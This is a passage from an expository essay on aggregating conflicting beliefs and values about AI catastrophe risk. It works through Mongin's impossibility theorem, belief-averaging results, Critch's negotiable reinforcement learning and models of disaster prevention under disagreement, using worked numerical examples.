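| Only the indifference half of the strong version | Positive, negative or zero | She copies one person or exactly reverses that person's ranking |
| Weak version | Positive or zero | She copies one person |
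| Strong version | Positive only | No such planner exists |

The conflict also arises between two people who disagree less sharply than Ana and Ben. Any difference between their probabilities is enough, even 1% against 1.1%, provided that their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposite.

For larger groups, Mongin assumes that nobody's utility function is a combination of the others', which is equivalent to everyone having a private pair of outcomes. He also proves a corresponding result for probabilities. If nobody's probabilities are a combination of the others', the weak version forces the planner to adopt one person's utilities, and the strong version requires everybody's utilities to be the same or exactly opposite, apart from scale. The condition on probabilities can hold only if there are at least as many states as people, so three people's doom estimates can never meet it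 when the only states are catastrophe and no catastrophe.

Without such conditions, a planner may be able to respect everyone. Suppose a society has two camps, and everyone within a camp has the same values. The members of one camp put the risk at 10% and 30%, and the members of the other put it at 15% and 25%, so both camps average 20%. A planner who uses 20% and adds up everyone's utilities satisfies even the strong version, because the errors in step 4 cancel out within each camp. She doesn't copy anyone, since no member shares her estimate and neither camp shares her mixture of values. But this solution is fragile, because with many events to estimate, the two camps' averages would have to match on all of them.

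### Giving up an assumption

The conflict disappears if people come to share their beliefs, because every square bracket in step 4 is zero when the planner uses the common probabilities. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, suggest that discussion could bring this about. In their model, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everybody's, where the weights reflect how much they trust one another. In one of their examples, the first person trusts herself and the other equally, and the second puts three quarters of his trust in himself. With those weights, Ana and Ben would move in the first round from 1% and 38% to 19.5% and 28.75%, and would eventually settle near 26%. A different averaging rule would lead them to a different consensus, as Billot and Qu acknowledge.

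Talking would not help the planner honour Ana and Ben's original agreement. Ana's risk tolerance for AI development was 5% and Ben's was 40%, so if talking led them both to an estimate of 26%, she would want to stop and he would want to proceed. The conflict would disappear because there would no longer be a unanimous choice to respect.

The impossibility also disappears when people share the same values. If everyone has the same utility function, the weighted sum in step 1 is the expected value of that function under a weighted average of their probabilities, so a planner who uses that average respects all their agreements. For example, if everyone's estimate of the risk is below the same tolerance threshold, the average is too.

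The planner can't choose the society's beliefs and values, but she can relax the demands on her own reasoning. The simplest way is to use the weighted sum W without splitting it into one probability and one utility. She then respects every unanimous preference, but some of her priorities are strange. In the safety-test example, with equal weights, a unit promised to the charity if the model passes counts for 0.99, against 0.62 for a unit promised to the hospital. If the units are promised only if the model fails, the figures are 0.01 and 0.38. She would favour the wildlife charity after a pass and the hospital after a failure, even though the test has nothing to do with either.

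Savage's axioms require an outcome to have the same value in every state, which rules out this pattern. Mongin shows that the paradox disappears under every version of the Pareto principle if the planner's utilities can vary freely with the state, but he does not regard this as a solution. When utilities can vary this way, a person's choices fit many pairs of probabilities and utilities, so we can't infer her estimate of the risk from her choices.

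Still, the requirement is hard to defend when the state is an AI catastrophe, because a grant to a hospital is worthless after human extinction. The standard objection to the requirement uses the states "the agent lives" and "the agent dies". Mongin therefore tests a compromise from Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. People report what they would prefer if they held some specified probabilities, which reveals how their utilities change from state to state. Their actual choices then reveal their probabilities. With two people, if the Pareto principle also covers the hypothetical preferences, much of the paradox returns, because in each state either the planner has one person's probability or everyone's utilities agree.

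For larger groups, the paradox returns only for events where people's wishes differ enough. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers, one who cares whether they climb or canoe and one who cares whether they picnic or swim. Both lose interest in all four activities in bad weather, so disagreeing only about the probability of bad weather need not cause a conflict. Extinction is like bad weather in this respect, but a safety test result is not. Mongin also doubts that people can make sense of preferences based on probabilities they don't hold, much as Metschl doubted Levi's test.

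Another proposal changes what the planner assigns probabilities to. *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity* (Billot and Vergopoulos, 2014) describes a father who can fund either a three-year degree for each of his two children or a doctorate for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child values the short degree at 3, the doctorate at 8 and nothing at 0, and thinks the other has a two-thirds chance of winning. Each therefore expects 8/3 from the doctorate plan and prefers the short degrees. If the father weights the children equally, he values the doctorate plan at 4 whatever single probability he uses, because one child is certain to receive 8. He values the short degrees at 3, so he overrules the children.

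Billot and Vergopoulos have the father assign probabilities to combinations of the children's opinions, such as "each thinks the other will win". He multiplies the children's probabilities together and gets 8/3 for the doctorate plan, in agreement with them. This satisfies a version of the Pareto principle and keeps the form of expected utility. But it gives a total probability of 5/9 to combinations in which both children win or both lose, neither of which can happen. For any ordinary choice, the method just takes the weighted sum of people's own expected utilities, so it would also let the two duellists fight. A planner deciding whether AI is dangerous needs a probability about AI, and this method does not provide one.

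### Planners with weaker standards of rationality

Perhaps a planner could do better at respecting everyone's preferences if she did not have to be so decisive or consistent. Stéphane Zuber investigated this in 2016 by weakening the requirement behind Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which states where two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that Zuber found it remained difficult to respect everyone's preferences.

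Eric Danan and colleagues, also in 2016, let each person and the planner hold a range of probabilities. Each ranks one option above another only if it does better across their whole range, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. The planner's range must then lie inside the range of everyone to whom she gives positive weight. If Ana considers 0.5% to 2% possible and Ben 1% to 50%, the planner can use the overlap, 1% to 2%. If Ben's range starts at 10%, she has to give one of them no weight.

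Nakamura shows that overlapping ranges are not enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In his model, each probability p has a penalty c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. A person ranks f at least as high as g if, at every p, the expected utility of f plus c(p) is at least the expected utility of g. An implausible probability can therefore prevent this ranking only if g does much better than f at that probability. Planners in this model may leave options unranked, and their rankings may not be transitive.

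Nakamura proves that the Pareto principle still makes the planner's utility a weighted sum, u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ plus a constant. The planner's penalty for each probability p must also be at least aᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i. Some probability must have a penalty of 0 for the planner, and it must then have a penalty of 0 for everyone with positive weight. So the planner has to ignore somebody unless everyone shares at least one most plausible probability. If Ana's only most plausible probability is 1% and Ben's is 1.5%, the planner must ignore one of them, even if each takes the other's figure seriously.

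The same conclusion follows from two weaker principles, that the planner respects unanimity when nothing is uncertain and that she defers to each person on options that affect only that person, such as the colour of a shirt. This makes the result harder to avoid for anyone who thinks a planner should leave private matters alone. Whether to develop advanced AI is not a private matter, but a planner who defers to Ana on every private wager, and gives her interests any weight, has to find Ana's favourite probability most plausible herself, and she uses that belief in public choices too.

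### Giving up the Pareto principle

If the planner keeps her standards of rationality and people keep disagreeing, she cannot always follow the Pareto principle. Mongin has a "highly qualified" preference for relaxing the principle. In his example, an insurer consults a panel of experts about a new policy. If the insurer can find out their probabilities and utilities, he can combine each set separately and apply the Pareto principle only to the utilities. He cannot do this if he can observe only which policies they prefer.

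This relies on distinguishing values, which the planner takes as given, from beliefs, which she can dispute. Mongin concedes that the two are hard to separate, since a hole in the ozone layer seems bad only to someone who accepts certain scientific claims. He concludes that applying the principle only to outcomes is weakly justified, though better justified than applying it to uncertain options.

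The planner can still respect some unanimous choices. Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only where people share the same beliefs, which allows the planner to average both probabilities and utilities. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) requires only minimal respect for unanimity and arrives at a different way of averaging the beliefs.

Which requirement to give up depends on how firmly one holds that the planner should maximise expected utility. According to Mongin, most writers keep that requirement as a matter of rationality and drop the Pareto principle. He thinks this needs further argument, because a standard that is right for individuals might not be right for a planner. His own argument from reasons does not require the planner to maximise expected utility. The theorem has the advantage of sharpness, since anyone who accepts both requirements must give one up.

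The two arguments are connected because the theorem depends on spurious unanimity. Mongin observes that the proof applies the Pareto principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, and fails if the spurious cases are excluded. In the safety-test example, Ana and Ben genuinely agree that their favourite causes should both receive more money, but their agreement on the scheme tied to the test is spurious because each would reject the scheme if they accepted the other's probability estimate.

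Each argument also applies to people who can avoid the other. The theorem is not a problem for someone who is happy for the planner to add up people's own expected utilities without forming her own estimate of the risk, but they still have to explain why the planner should endorse a choice that rests on incompatible forecasts. Someone who rejects Mongin's premise that preferences are not reasons can dismiss the argument from reasons, but still has to explain how a planner who respects every unanimous preference can have a single view about the risk.

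## Arguments for respecting unanimity when beliefs conflict

Mongin's case against giving weight to spurious agreements depends on his premise that preferences alone give a planner no reason to act. Anyone who rejects this premise needs to explain why preferences have authority. The most familiar explanation starts from consent.

### Consent

If Ana and Ben both want to take a risk that nobody else bears, it seems they have the right to take it. Arguments from democratic sovereignty apply the same reasoning to whole societies. On that view, a planner would have no authority to halt AI development against the wishes of every citizen, however good her forecast.

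Mongin replies that a vote is not a preference, as his example of the strategic election shows. Voters also do not decide for themselves, since each only proposes that something be done for all. Mongin suspects that spurious agreement is a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not one serious enough to call that sovereignty into question.

An official with the power to ban AI development can consistently believe that a ban would be better and that she may not impose it. In practice, the consent argument would then prevent the ban without supporting the Pareto principle.

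Even if read as a claim about authority, the argument covers only the people who consented, but an AI catastrophe would also kill children and people under other governments. Most legal systems also don't treat consent as final. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who observed in 1947 that even "sane" adults are not allowed to eat and drink whatever they think best, or to sell themselves to consume more now.

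Mongin suggests that the Pareto principle gets much of its appeal from a different principle, that society should choose an option if it brings more welfare to every member. He calls this compatible welfare and thinks it deserves serious consideration, though it has critics. But people can prefer what will not make them better off, and under uncertainty a planner can't tell whether an option will raise everyone's welfare without some view of the probabilities. In the two-bloc race, she can at least rule out that everyone will be better off, because either one bloc loses or both are destroyed.

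### Overruling everyone

A defender of unanimity can question the planner's competence instead of appealing to consent. Ana and Ben have thought about the risk and both want to proceed. If the planner stops them, she replaces the forecasts of everyone whose life is at stake with her own, and the defender can ask what entitles her to do that.

Ana and Ben share a preference, but their beliefs contradict each other, so a planner who adopts any estimate must disagree with at least one of them. The case for respecting unanimity is much stronger when people share a forecast. If Ana and Ben both put the risk at 2%, a planner who acts on 30% has to claim to know something they don't.

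How much she has to claim to know depends on the gamble. She needs no knowledge of AI to see that the two blocs can't both be right about the race. With Ana and Ben, she needs her own estimate of the risk. Their combined gain from success is 5 and their combined loss from catastrophe is 25, so if she weighs them equally, she should stop them only if she puts the risk above 5/30, or about 17%. If she puts it at 25%, she rejects Ana's forecast as much too low and also has to overrule Ben, who would still proceed at 25%.

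### Outcomes that are themselves gambles

Many critics of the ex ante Pareto principle still accept the ex post version. The philosopher John Broome, and separately Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, attacked this compromise in the 1990s. As Mongin reports their objection, decision theory treats outcomes as final only by convention. Any real outcome is a bundle of further uncertain consequences, each of which could be analysed in turn, without end. An outcome is therefore itself an uncertain option, so it is inconsistent to apply the Pareto principle to outcomes but not to uncertain options. Mongin calls the critique powerful, though he does not work it out formally.

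An invented extension of Ana and Ben's case shows how much can depend on how detailed the description of the outcomes is. Suppose that if AI development goes well, either public bodies or private companies will control the technology. Ana wants and expects public control, while Ben wants and expects private control.

| If development goes well | Probability of public control | Utility of public control | Utility of private control | Expected utility of success |
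|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | +2 | −8 | +1 |
| Ben | 10% | −5 | +5 | +4 |
| Sum | | −3 | −3 | +5 |

The expected utilities of success, +1 for Ana and +4 for Ben, are the same as before. A planner who treats "success" as a final outcome finds that both rank it above stopping, and she respects that ranking, as the ex post principle requires. If she also considers who ends up in control after success, she finds that their agreement about success is as spurious as the agreement in the bridge story, because whoever that is, the two of them together are 3 units worse off than if they had stopped.

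The instability could be resolved in more than one way. Broome's argument can lead a reader to apply the Pareto principle at every level of detail, or to conclude with Mongin that it is unreliable at every level, including where nothing is uncertain. A middle course seems better. Mongin observes that the ex post writers, despite their labels, distinguish cases where people's probabilities agree from cases where they differ, and a planner can draw that line at any level of detail. She should describe outcomes in enough detail that any remaining disagreement about their consequences would not change anyone's ranking, though she will never be certain that she has done so.

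### Adding up people's own expectations

The defender still has to say how the planner should choose without forming her own estimate. The simplest answer is to add Ana's expected utility, calculated with her 1% probability, to Ben's, calculated with his 38%, and pick the option with the highest total. This avoids the impossibility theorem by keeping the Pareto principle and giving up a single probability for each event.

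The method gives each bloc 0.1 for racing, a total of +0.2 compared with 0 for a joint halt, so the planner favours racing. Her preference looks different when she considers each possible outcome of the race.

| Result | Bloc A | Bloc B | Sum | Sum under a joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| B wins | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | −5 | −5 | −10 | 0 |

Racing is worse than halting in every row. A planner with a single forecast could not value the race above −1, whatever probabilities she used. The planner who adds up the blocs' own expectations gets +0.2 only because she gives A an 80% chance of winning when she counts A's gains and gives B an 80% chance when she counts B's. She knows in advance that she will regret choosing to race, however it turns out. If she learned who would win, she would switch to halting, whichever bloc it was.

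A defender can point out that this objection weighs one bloc's gains against the other's losses. When A wins, A is glad of the race, and both blocs are worse off than under a halt only in the catastrophe. If the planner gave A more than two thirds of the total weight, A's victory would count as a gain overall and the objection would fail. But her method already commits her to weights, and with equal weights, or any ratio up to two to one, she condemns the race in every row by the same standard she uses to approve it.

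Defenders can also deny that she has any view about outcomes apart from people's forecasts. That is consistent, but strange for someone who will have to live with the outcome in one of the three rows. In general, according to Mongin and Pivato, one can hold both the ex ante and the ex post criteria under risk, when everyone uses the same probabilities, but not under uncertainty.

The method has no such consequence for Ana and Ben, as long as each of them values success the same however it comes about. Proceeding gives them a combined utility of +5 in success and −25 in catastrophe, while stopping gives 0, so proceeding is better in one state and worse in the other. Their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probability of catastrophe, add up to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. A planner who put the probability at 13.3%, which lies between their estimates of 1% and 38%, would get the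 same total, since 5 − 30 × 0.133 = 1.0.

This is true of common-stakes gambles in general. A person's stake is the difference between her utility in success and in catastrophe, which is 20 for Ana and 10 for Ben. The sum of people's expected utilities equals the total a planner would calculate using the average of their doom estimates, weighted by their stakes. Here that average is (20 × 1% + 10 × 38%)/30, or about 13%. The average is an ordinary probability as long as everyone's stake is positive.

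A smaller problem is that the planner's implied forecast moves toward the estimate of whoever has the most at stake. If Ben had ten times as much to gain and to lose, with the same estimate and risk tolerance, the weighted average would rise from 13.3% to 31.8%, though nothing about AI would have changed. This weighting is reasonable if the planner is dividing up a shared decision, but hard to defend if she is trying to estimate the risk accurately.

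### Weights that shift towards accurate forecasters

In computer science, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) reaches the same sum by considering what two parties with different beliefs should want from a machine that acts for both of them over time. Its motivating case is a pair of nations choosing between one jointly owned AI system and an arms race. The parties choose a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what the machine will do after each thing it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

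The derivation has two steps. Because the machine can choose between policies at random, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], with each expectation using that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is then an average over possible observations, so after the machine observes o, its next action must maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

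The weight on each party's interests is multiplied by P(o), the probability that the party gave to what actually happened. The machine therefore gives more and more priority to whoever predicted its observations better. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't follow the second policy. If Alice's weight is between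 one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell describe the second policy as a way of settling a bet. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, state the same theorem and add an experiment with a simple agent of this kind.

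This explains why the planner favoured the wildlife charity after an AI model passed its safety test and the hospital after it failed. She was settling Ana and Ben's bet on the test. If they start with equal weights, a pass gives Ana 61% of the total weight and a failure gives Ben 97%.

Being right about a safety test does not make Ben's charitable priorities any better, so it may not be a good reason to fund a hospital. Critch suggests an interpretation in which the machine assigns probabilities to two possible worlds, one where Ana is right about both facts and values and one where Ben is. Evidence about the facts is then also evidence about the values. He admits that people often regard such a mixture as a type error. Two self-interested parties would agree to the policy in a negotiation, but a planner who wants to know what is best would look for a stronger reason to adopt it.

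The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them in response. Critch notes that this assumption is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, since she might give up some control in exchange for his information. The parties might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms. Pareto optimality is itself a weak requirement, since a policy that serves only one party meets it.

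Still, under this result the two blocs can have a better option than racing. Suppose they could replace the race with a harmless contest that gives the winner the same advantage over the loser. Each bloc would put its chance of winning at 8/9, which is its 80% chance of winning the race adjusted to exclude catastrophe. It would value the contest at 8/9 − 2/9 = 0.67, compared with the 0.1 it expects from racing. If the contest is available, the full Pareto principle ranks racing below it. The contest removes the catastrophe but not the mistaken optimism, since the blocs' summed utility would still be −1 whoever won. The loser would also have to accept the outcome. Critch and Russell similarly say that contracts of this kind help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled.

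### Betting on extinction

In Critch's own example of such a bet, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice asks the machine to prioritize her values if they come, in exchange for prioritizing Bob's if they don't. The arrangement makes sense only if the machine can still do something for Alice after the Horsemen arrive.

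Extinction removes that half of the bargain. If everyone is dead, no later action by the machine can benefit anyone, so the large weight Ben would gain by being right is useless to him. The other half still applies. Each time humanity survives a gamble to which Ana gave a 1% risk and Ben 38%, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is multiplied by 0.99/0.62, or about 1.6. If they start with equal weights, Ana has 91% of the total after five such gambles. This shift is correct, because survival is evidence for her view. But a shift towards Ben can never happen while anyone is alive to benefit from it, so he risks losing influence without any chance of gaining influence he can use.

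If the machine makes no decisions before the gamble, the shift makes no practical difference, because the parties could have bargained for different starting weights. It matters when they can trade influence or resources before the event for influence or resources after it. Ana could give Ben one unit today in return for 1.3 units later if the world still exists. Assuming a unit is worth as much to them later as now, she expects to gain 0.99 × 1.3 − 1 = 0.29 units and he expects to gain 1 − 0.62 × 1.3 = 0.19. Both would expect to gain from any repayment between 1.01 and 1.61 units.

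People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first, which gives the pessimist a better life beforehand. The payment doesn't lower the risk, and it can't make up for a loss that Ben values at −6. His utility function already includes that loss, and he wanted to proceed anyway. No plausible loan would be enough for someone like Carla, who shares his estimate of roughly 40% and thinks catastrophe is nineteen times as bad as success is good.

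### When optimists and pessimists must both agree to pay

The bets also affect how much people will spend on preventing a disaster. *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* (Baker, Hollifield and Osambela, 2018) examines what disagreeing constituencies will agree to pay for. The researchers deliberately leave aside whether a planner should respect conflicting beliefs.

Baker and colleagues model an economy with an optimist and a pessimist, who act as two equally large voting blocs. Occasional disasters destroy part of the capital stock. The two have the same tastes and agree about how severe disasters are, but the pessimist thinks they are about three times as frequent. Markets are complete and frictionless, so people can buy and sell insurance against every possible event at no extra cost. A policy passes only if both blocs accept it, and support is measured by the highest permanent consumption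 tax they would accept to fund it. Baker and colleagues calibrated the disagreement to professional forecasts of economic growth and compared the results with those for an economy that has the same growth and stock-market statistics but no disagreement.

| Highest acceptable tax | No disagreement | Disagreement, with compensation between blocs | Disagreement, without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
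| To make disasters harmless | 55.3% | 46.1% | 43.3% |
| To prevent disasters | 55.7% | 38.1% | 33.8% |

The largest fall is from 55.7% to 33.8%, or about 40%. Baker and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts. About 17 of the 40 points come from private insurance, because the pessimist buys cover from the optimist, who worries less about the risk and ends up bearing it. Another 15 points come from speculation. Each side thinks it is making money from the other's mistaken forecast, and prevention would end those expected gains. This is why the blocs will pay less to prevent disasters than to make them harmless, even though the economy ends up almost equally safe. The last 8 points are political, because without side payments the less willing bloc sets the limit.

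A small case illustrates the speculative part. Suppose that next period's consumption will stay level unless a rising sea halves it. The optimist puts the chance of that at 10% and the pessimist at 30%, and they start with equal wealth and do not discount the future. By the formulas for the paper's two-period version, the optimist would accept a tax of up to 3.4% for a seawall that made the flood harmless, but only 1.6% to stop the sea from rising. The pessimist would accept up to 9.9% for the seawall and 8.6% to stop the rise. Both would accept a higher tax for the seawall because it lets them keep betting on whether the sea will rise.

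In one result, optimists and pessimists both support a policy that makes disasters more frequent. They initially agree that minor disasters, each destroying 1% of capital, arrive at a rate of 0.1. The optimists think the policy would raise the rate to 0.11, and the pessimists think it would raise it to 0.4. Both know the policy is destructive, yet for most divisions of wealth between them they would give up more than 10% of consumption to have it, because their disagreement about the new rate gives them something to bet on.

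The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. The calibration infers the frequency of disasters from stock returns, which gives a higher rate than historical counts do, and this partly explains why the acceptable taxes are high. The gap between the economies with and without disagreement also depends on how readily people shift consumption over time when returns change. If they do so less readily, the gap shrinks and can reverse.

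### Catastrophes that nobody can insure

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the assumption of complete markets is the first to fail, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. The pessimist then can't pass the risk to the optimist, so the 17 points attributed to insurance in the model disappear. Most of the speculative part disappears too, because the pessimist's expected winnings were payouts after disasters, though loans like the one between Ana and Ben could replace a little of it. Both changes should make the pessimist more willing to pay for prevention than he is in the model.

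The model also assumes that disasters recur and leave an economy behind. The optimist's share of wealth rises slowly in quiet years and drops when a disaster strikes, much as the weights do in Critch's theorem. In a simulated six-year path, the acceptable tax falls gradually through the calm years and then jumps after four disasters in a row. It jumps because wealth has moved to the pessimist, even though neither bloc has learned anything. If the disaster is extinction, support for the tax declines slowly beforehand and never recovers.

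The political part of the argument still holds, since a veto doesn't depend on insurance. Suppose a safety programme could remove all risk of AI catastrophe but would take a fixed share of the benefits. Ana values proceeding at 0.8 and safe development at 1, so she would give up at most 20% of the benefits. Ben values proceeding at 0.2 and safe development at 4, so he would give up as much as 95%. If both had to give up the same share, they would both accept the programme only if it took no more than 20%. If Ben could transfer some of his benefits to Ana, one for one, it could take up to 80%. Side payments would matter far more here than in the model, because Ana's and Ben's estimates are much further apart than the professional forecasts that Baker and colleagues used.

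Support for riskier policies also mostly disappears when only survivors can collect payouts, because a pessimist gains nothing from making a catastrophe more likely if it would leave no one to pay him. The exception is a gamble with a prize for the side that survives and wins. Each of the two blocs expects to win the prize, so both can favour a 10% risk of destruction even without an insurance market.

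## Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler: unanimity counts only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to options where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. A planner who accepts this restriction escapes the impossibility theorem, but she also has to average people's probabilities, a requirement that isn't explicit in the restriction.

### Agreed events and lotteries

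The setting is the same as for the impossibility theorem. Gilboa and colleagues call an option a lottery if all the individuals give the same probability to every event that decides its outcome. The individuals then agree on how likely each outcome is, though they may value the outcomes differently. The restricted Pareto condition requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the individuals are.

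People can agree on the probability of an event that depends on something they disagree about. Ana gave an AI model a 1% chance of failing its safety test, and Ben gave it 38%. Suppose someone also tosses a fair coin, and consider the event "heads and the model fails, or tails and the model passes". Ana's probability for it is half of 1% plus half of 99%, and Ben's is half of 38% plus half of 62%, so both are 50%. They agree about this event and about the coin, but they disagree about "heads and the model fails", which has a probability of 0.5% for Ana and 19% for Ben.

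Proceeding with AI development is not a lottery for Ana and Ben, because Ana puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and Ben puts it at 38%. The condition therefore doesn't require the planner to follow their agreement, whereas Mongin's repaired principle would have. Racing is not a lottery for the two blocs either. Both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but bloc A puts its own chance of winning at 80% and bloc B puts A's chance at 10%.

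The 2004 theorem states that the restricted Pareto condition holds exactly when the planner's probabilities and her utilities are both weighted sums of the individuals':

P₀(E) = v₁P₁(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E) for every event E, where v₁ + … + vₙ = 1

u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), plus a constant, for every outcome x

The weights on beliefs (v) can differ from the weights on utilities (w). The theorem assumes that any event with positive probability can be split into events with smaller positive probabilities, that probabilities add up over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, and that utilities are bounded.

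### Why the planner has to average

The proof begins with events that every individual gives a probability of ½. Suppose the planner gives one such event, E, a higher probability, and that she prefers outcome x to outcome y. Option *a* produces x if E happens and y if it doesn't, and option *b* does the reverse. Each individual expects an even chance of x from both options, so he is indifferent between them, whatever he thinks of x and y. The planner strictly prefers *a*, which violates the condition. She must therefore give E a probability of ½ as well.

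Next, suppose each person considers two events, E and F, equally likely, although the figure may vary from person to person. Everyone then gives "heads and E, or tails and not F" a probability of ½ on a fair coin. The planner must too, so she has to give E and F the same probability. Suppose, for example, that Ana and Ben put the chance that the company delays the model's release at 1% and 38%, just as they do for a failed test. A planner who puts failure at 20% and delay at 5% gives "heads and the model fails, or tails and the release is on time" a probability of 10% + 47.5% = 57.5%. She would rather bet on that event than against it, while Ana and Ben would be indifferent. To respect their indifference, she has to give failure and delay the same probability, although Ana and Ben disagree about both.

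The general proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov in place of the coin. The probabilities that the planner and all the individuals give to an event can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Lyapunov's theorem implies that the points for all possible events form a convex set, which means the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If one event has probabilities of 1% and 38% and another has 5% and 50%, there must also be an event with 3% and 44%.

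The planner's probability for an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it, and the dependence is linear. If each individual's probability for an event is halfway between their probabilities for E and F, the planner's is too, and the same holds for every other mixture. The planner also gives the impossible event a probability of 0. A function that preserves mixtures and is 0 when all the individuals' probabilities are 0 is a weighted sum. The weights add to 1 because everybody, including the planner, gives the certain event a probability of 1.

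To derive the planner's utility, Gilboa and colleagues use a consequence of Lyapunov's theorem. For any list of probabilities that add up to 1, there is a way to divide the possible states into events to which the planner and every individual assign exactly those probabilities. Every gamble with known odds, such as a bet at roulette, therefore has a counterpart among the lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these lotteries and implies that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

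The converse is easier to prove. A planner who uses weighted sums gives every agreed event its agreed probability, because the weights on beliefs add up to 1. If all the individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, each person's utility has the same expected value under both, so the weighted sum does too.

Surprisingly, a condition about options on which people's beliefs agree determines what the planner must believe when they disagree. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante 2024) also considers a weaker condition, which covers only events on which the planner shares the individuals' probability. Under that condition her utility must still be a weighted sum of theirs, but her beliefs can be anything. She has to average their beliefs, then, because the stronger condition makes her defer to their shared probability even when she would have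 chosen a different one. This assumes that the individuals know better than she does, which the objections from information challenge.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem puts no other limit on the weights. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may simply adopt one person's beliefs. She may even give someone a negative weight, provided that no event ends up with a negative probability. If she puts a weight of −0.5 on Ana's estimate of catastrophe and 1.5 on Ben's, her own estimate is −0.5% + 57% = 56.5%, higher than either of theirs. Suitable weights can produce any figure for a single event on which two people disagree. The theorem constrains her beliefs only because she must use the same weights for every other event.

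The planner's values are even less constrained. Brandl (2020) observes in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that the utility half of the theorem can be trivially true when a society has at least as many people as outcomes, because every utility function is then some weighted sum of theirs. In the AI choice, Ana and Ben are enough even though there are three outcomes. If each has a weight of −1, the planner values success at −5 and catastrophe at +25.

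Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions, borrowed from Harsanyi and Mongin, rule out negative weights. The planner's doom estimate must then lie between Ana's 1% and Ben's 38%, and the planner's risk tolerance between 5% and 40%. Her choice still depends on the weights. If she weights Ana's and Ben's utilities equally, her tolerance is about 17%. She then proceeds if she gives Ana's beliefs 60% of the weight, which makes her estimate 15.8%, but stops if she weights their beliefs equally, which makes it 19.5%.

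This freedom limits what the theorem can achieve politically. Gilboa and colleagues worry that a ruling party might feel excused from trying to combine the preferences of a whole society if nobody could do it, so they find their result encouraging. But a party could satisfy the restricted Pareto condition while giving all the weight to its own supporters. Requiring positive weights would prevent this only formally, because the party could still make its opponents' weights as small as it likes.

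Because the condition leaves the weights open, it also does not rule out the duel. A planner could still approve of it if she adopted the first man's forecast and gave the second man less than 1/41 of the weight she gave the first.

### Conditions that lead to the same averages

Brandl finds the weights by looking for a rule that covers every possible society, whereas Gilboa and colleagues consider one society at a time. His main requirement, restricted monotonicity, concerns a person who starts out indifferent between all options. Suppose the planner is at that point indifferent between options f and g. The person then comes to prefer f, and for each option, his beliefs assign every outcome the same probability as the planner's beliefs did. The planner should now prefer f too. Combined with faithfulness, which requires society to be indifferent if everybody is, restricted monotonicity implies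 Gilboa and colleagues' condition.

He adds four further requirements:

- Nobody can simply impose his beliefs on society.
- Small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in society's.
- It makes no difference which person holds which preferences.
- Society's ranking of a set of options depends only on people's preferences within that set, as long as each option outside it has an equivalent inside it in everyone's eyes.

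Only one rule meets all the requirements, except in societies where people's utilities are all identical or exactly opposite. Under this rule, the planner takes a plain average of people's beliefs, rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities.

Brandl's proof needs at least three people and four outcomes, but the rule can be applied to Ana and Ben. After rescaling, stopping is worth 0.95 to Ana and 0.60 to Ben, or 1.55 in total. At their average doom estimate of 19.5%, proceeding is worth 0.805 to each, or 1.61 in total, so the planner proceeds. When everyone regards success as the best outcome and catastrophe as the worst, stopping is worth 1 − t to each person, where t is that person's risk tolerance. The planner then proceeds if the average doom estimate is below the average risk tolerance, which is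 22.5% here. Without rescaling, the planner stopped at the same estimate, because the gap between Ana's best and worst outcomes was twice Ben's, a difference that rescaling removes.

The rule favours a halt for the two blocs. After rescaling, the race is worth 0.675 to each bloc at their average forecast, compared with 0.83 for halting.

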